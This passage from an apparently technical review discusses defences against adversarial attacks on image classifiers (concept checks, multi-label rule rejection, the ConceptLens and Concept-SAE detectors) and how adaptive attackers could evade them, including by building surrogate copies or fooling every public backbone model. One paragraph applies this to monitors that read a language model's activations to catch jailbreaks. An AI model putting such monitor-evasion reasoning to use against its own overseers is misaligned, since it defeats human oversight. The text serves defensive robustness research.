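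The other defence, adversarial interpretation distillation, trains the explanation method on pictures from the two-goal attack. Zhang and colleagues report that it narrows the gap and may make the maps harder to manipulate. It suits methods such as RTS, which use a separate network to produce the map, but not gradient maps, which have no parameters of their own to train.

#### What changes when the check uses concepts

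A defender can combine a class check, which tests whether the classifier's concepts suit its predicted label, with an outside check, which tests whether a second model detects the same concepts in the picture. The attacker then has to fool both models, and how hard this is depends on how differently they respond to changes in the picture.

### Rejecting outputs that break known rules

Some checks need no second model. A multi-label classifier can give one picture several labels, and some combinations make no sense, such as "cat" without "animal". In *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, Melacci and colleagues reject outputs that break such rules, and they tested the method against informed attackers. There is little work to compare it with. *LESSON* (2024), a paper about attacks on multi-label classifiers, describes research on these attacks as much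 scarcer than research on single-label attacks, and mentions domain knowledge and randomized smoothing as defences.

Ten yes-or-no labels have 1,024 possible combinations. If the rules allow 20 of them, an attack that scrambled the labels at random would pass about 2% of the time. An attacker who knows the rules would instead aim for one of the 19 allowed combinations that are wrong for the picture. The rules can't reject these because each is correct for some other picture.

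The rules still make the attacker's task harder. If any two allowed combinations differ in at least d labels, the attacker has to change at least d labels at once. This is harder when the labels respond to different changes in the picture than when they respond to the same ones. Chen and Zhao's traffic sign results suggest that changing several labels together can be fairly easy.

Like a class check, rules can catch some attacks that change concepts, provided the false concept breaks a rule. But strict rules cause false alarms. For example, a rule that blue jays have crests would reject a correctly labelled blue jay if another bird hides the jay's crest and the model predicts no crest.

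### Whether recent concept detectors faced this test

Neither of the two 2025 image detectors, ConceptLens and Concept-SAE, was tested against attacks designed to evade it. Ding and colleagues tested Concept-SAE only against FGSM. The obvious next test is an attack that changes the label while keeping the concept scores close to 0 or 1.

Chang and colleagues do discuss attackers who know about ConceptLens, but they argue that such attacks would be impractical and don't test one. They give three reasons:

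- Model developers would use ConceptLens privately, so an attacker would have to build a copy.
- Attacking the copy and the classifier together would need careful tuning and a lot of time.
- Attackers who can only send queries rely on smooth decision boundaries, and Chang and colleagues describe the detector's boundary as discrete.

The first reason is partly convincing, although ConceptLens uses ALBEF, which is publicly available. The second is doubtful, since Zhang and colleagues had to balance two goals and still succeeded in at least 96% of cases. The third seems mistaken, because the detector flags a picture when the distance D exceeds a threshold, so its boundary is an ellipsoid, which is smooth. An attacker who sees only "alarm" or "no alarm" gets less information than one who sees D, but that is true of any detector that hides its scores.

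Monitors that read concepts from a language model's activations need the same test, because a high detection rate on existing jailbreaks doesn't show how well they would detect attacks designed to evade them.

ConceptLens may still have an advantage over AmI, because it doesn't share weights with the classifier it protects, whereas AmI's second network is a modified copy of the classifier. The model inside ConceptLens can also be replaced. With BLIP instead of ALBEF, it caught at least 98.5% of every kind of attack on CIFAR-10, though none of these attacks targeted the detector. A defender could therefore keep the choice of model secret or change it from time to time. An attacker could respond by trying to fool all of the few public models the defender might be using, so ConceptLens should be tested against that attack.
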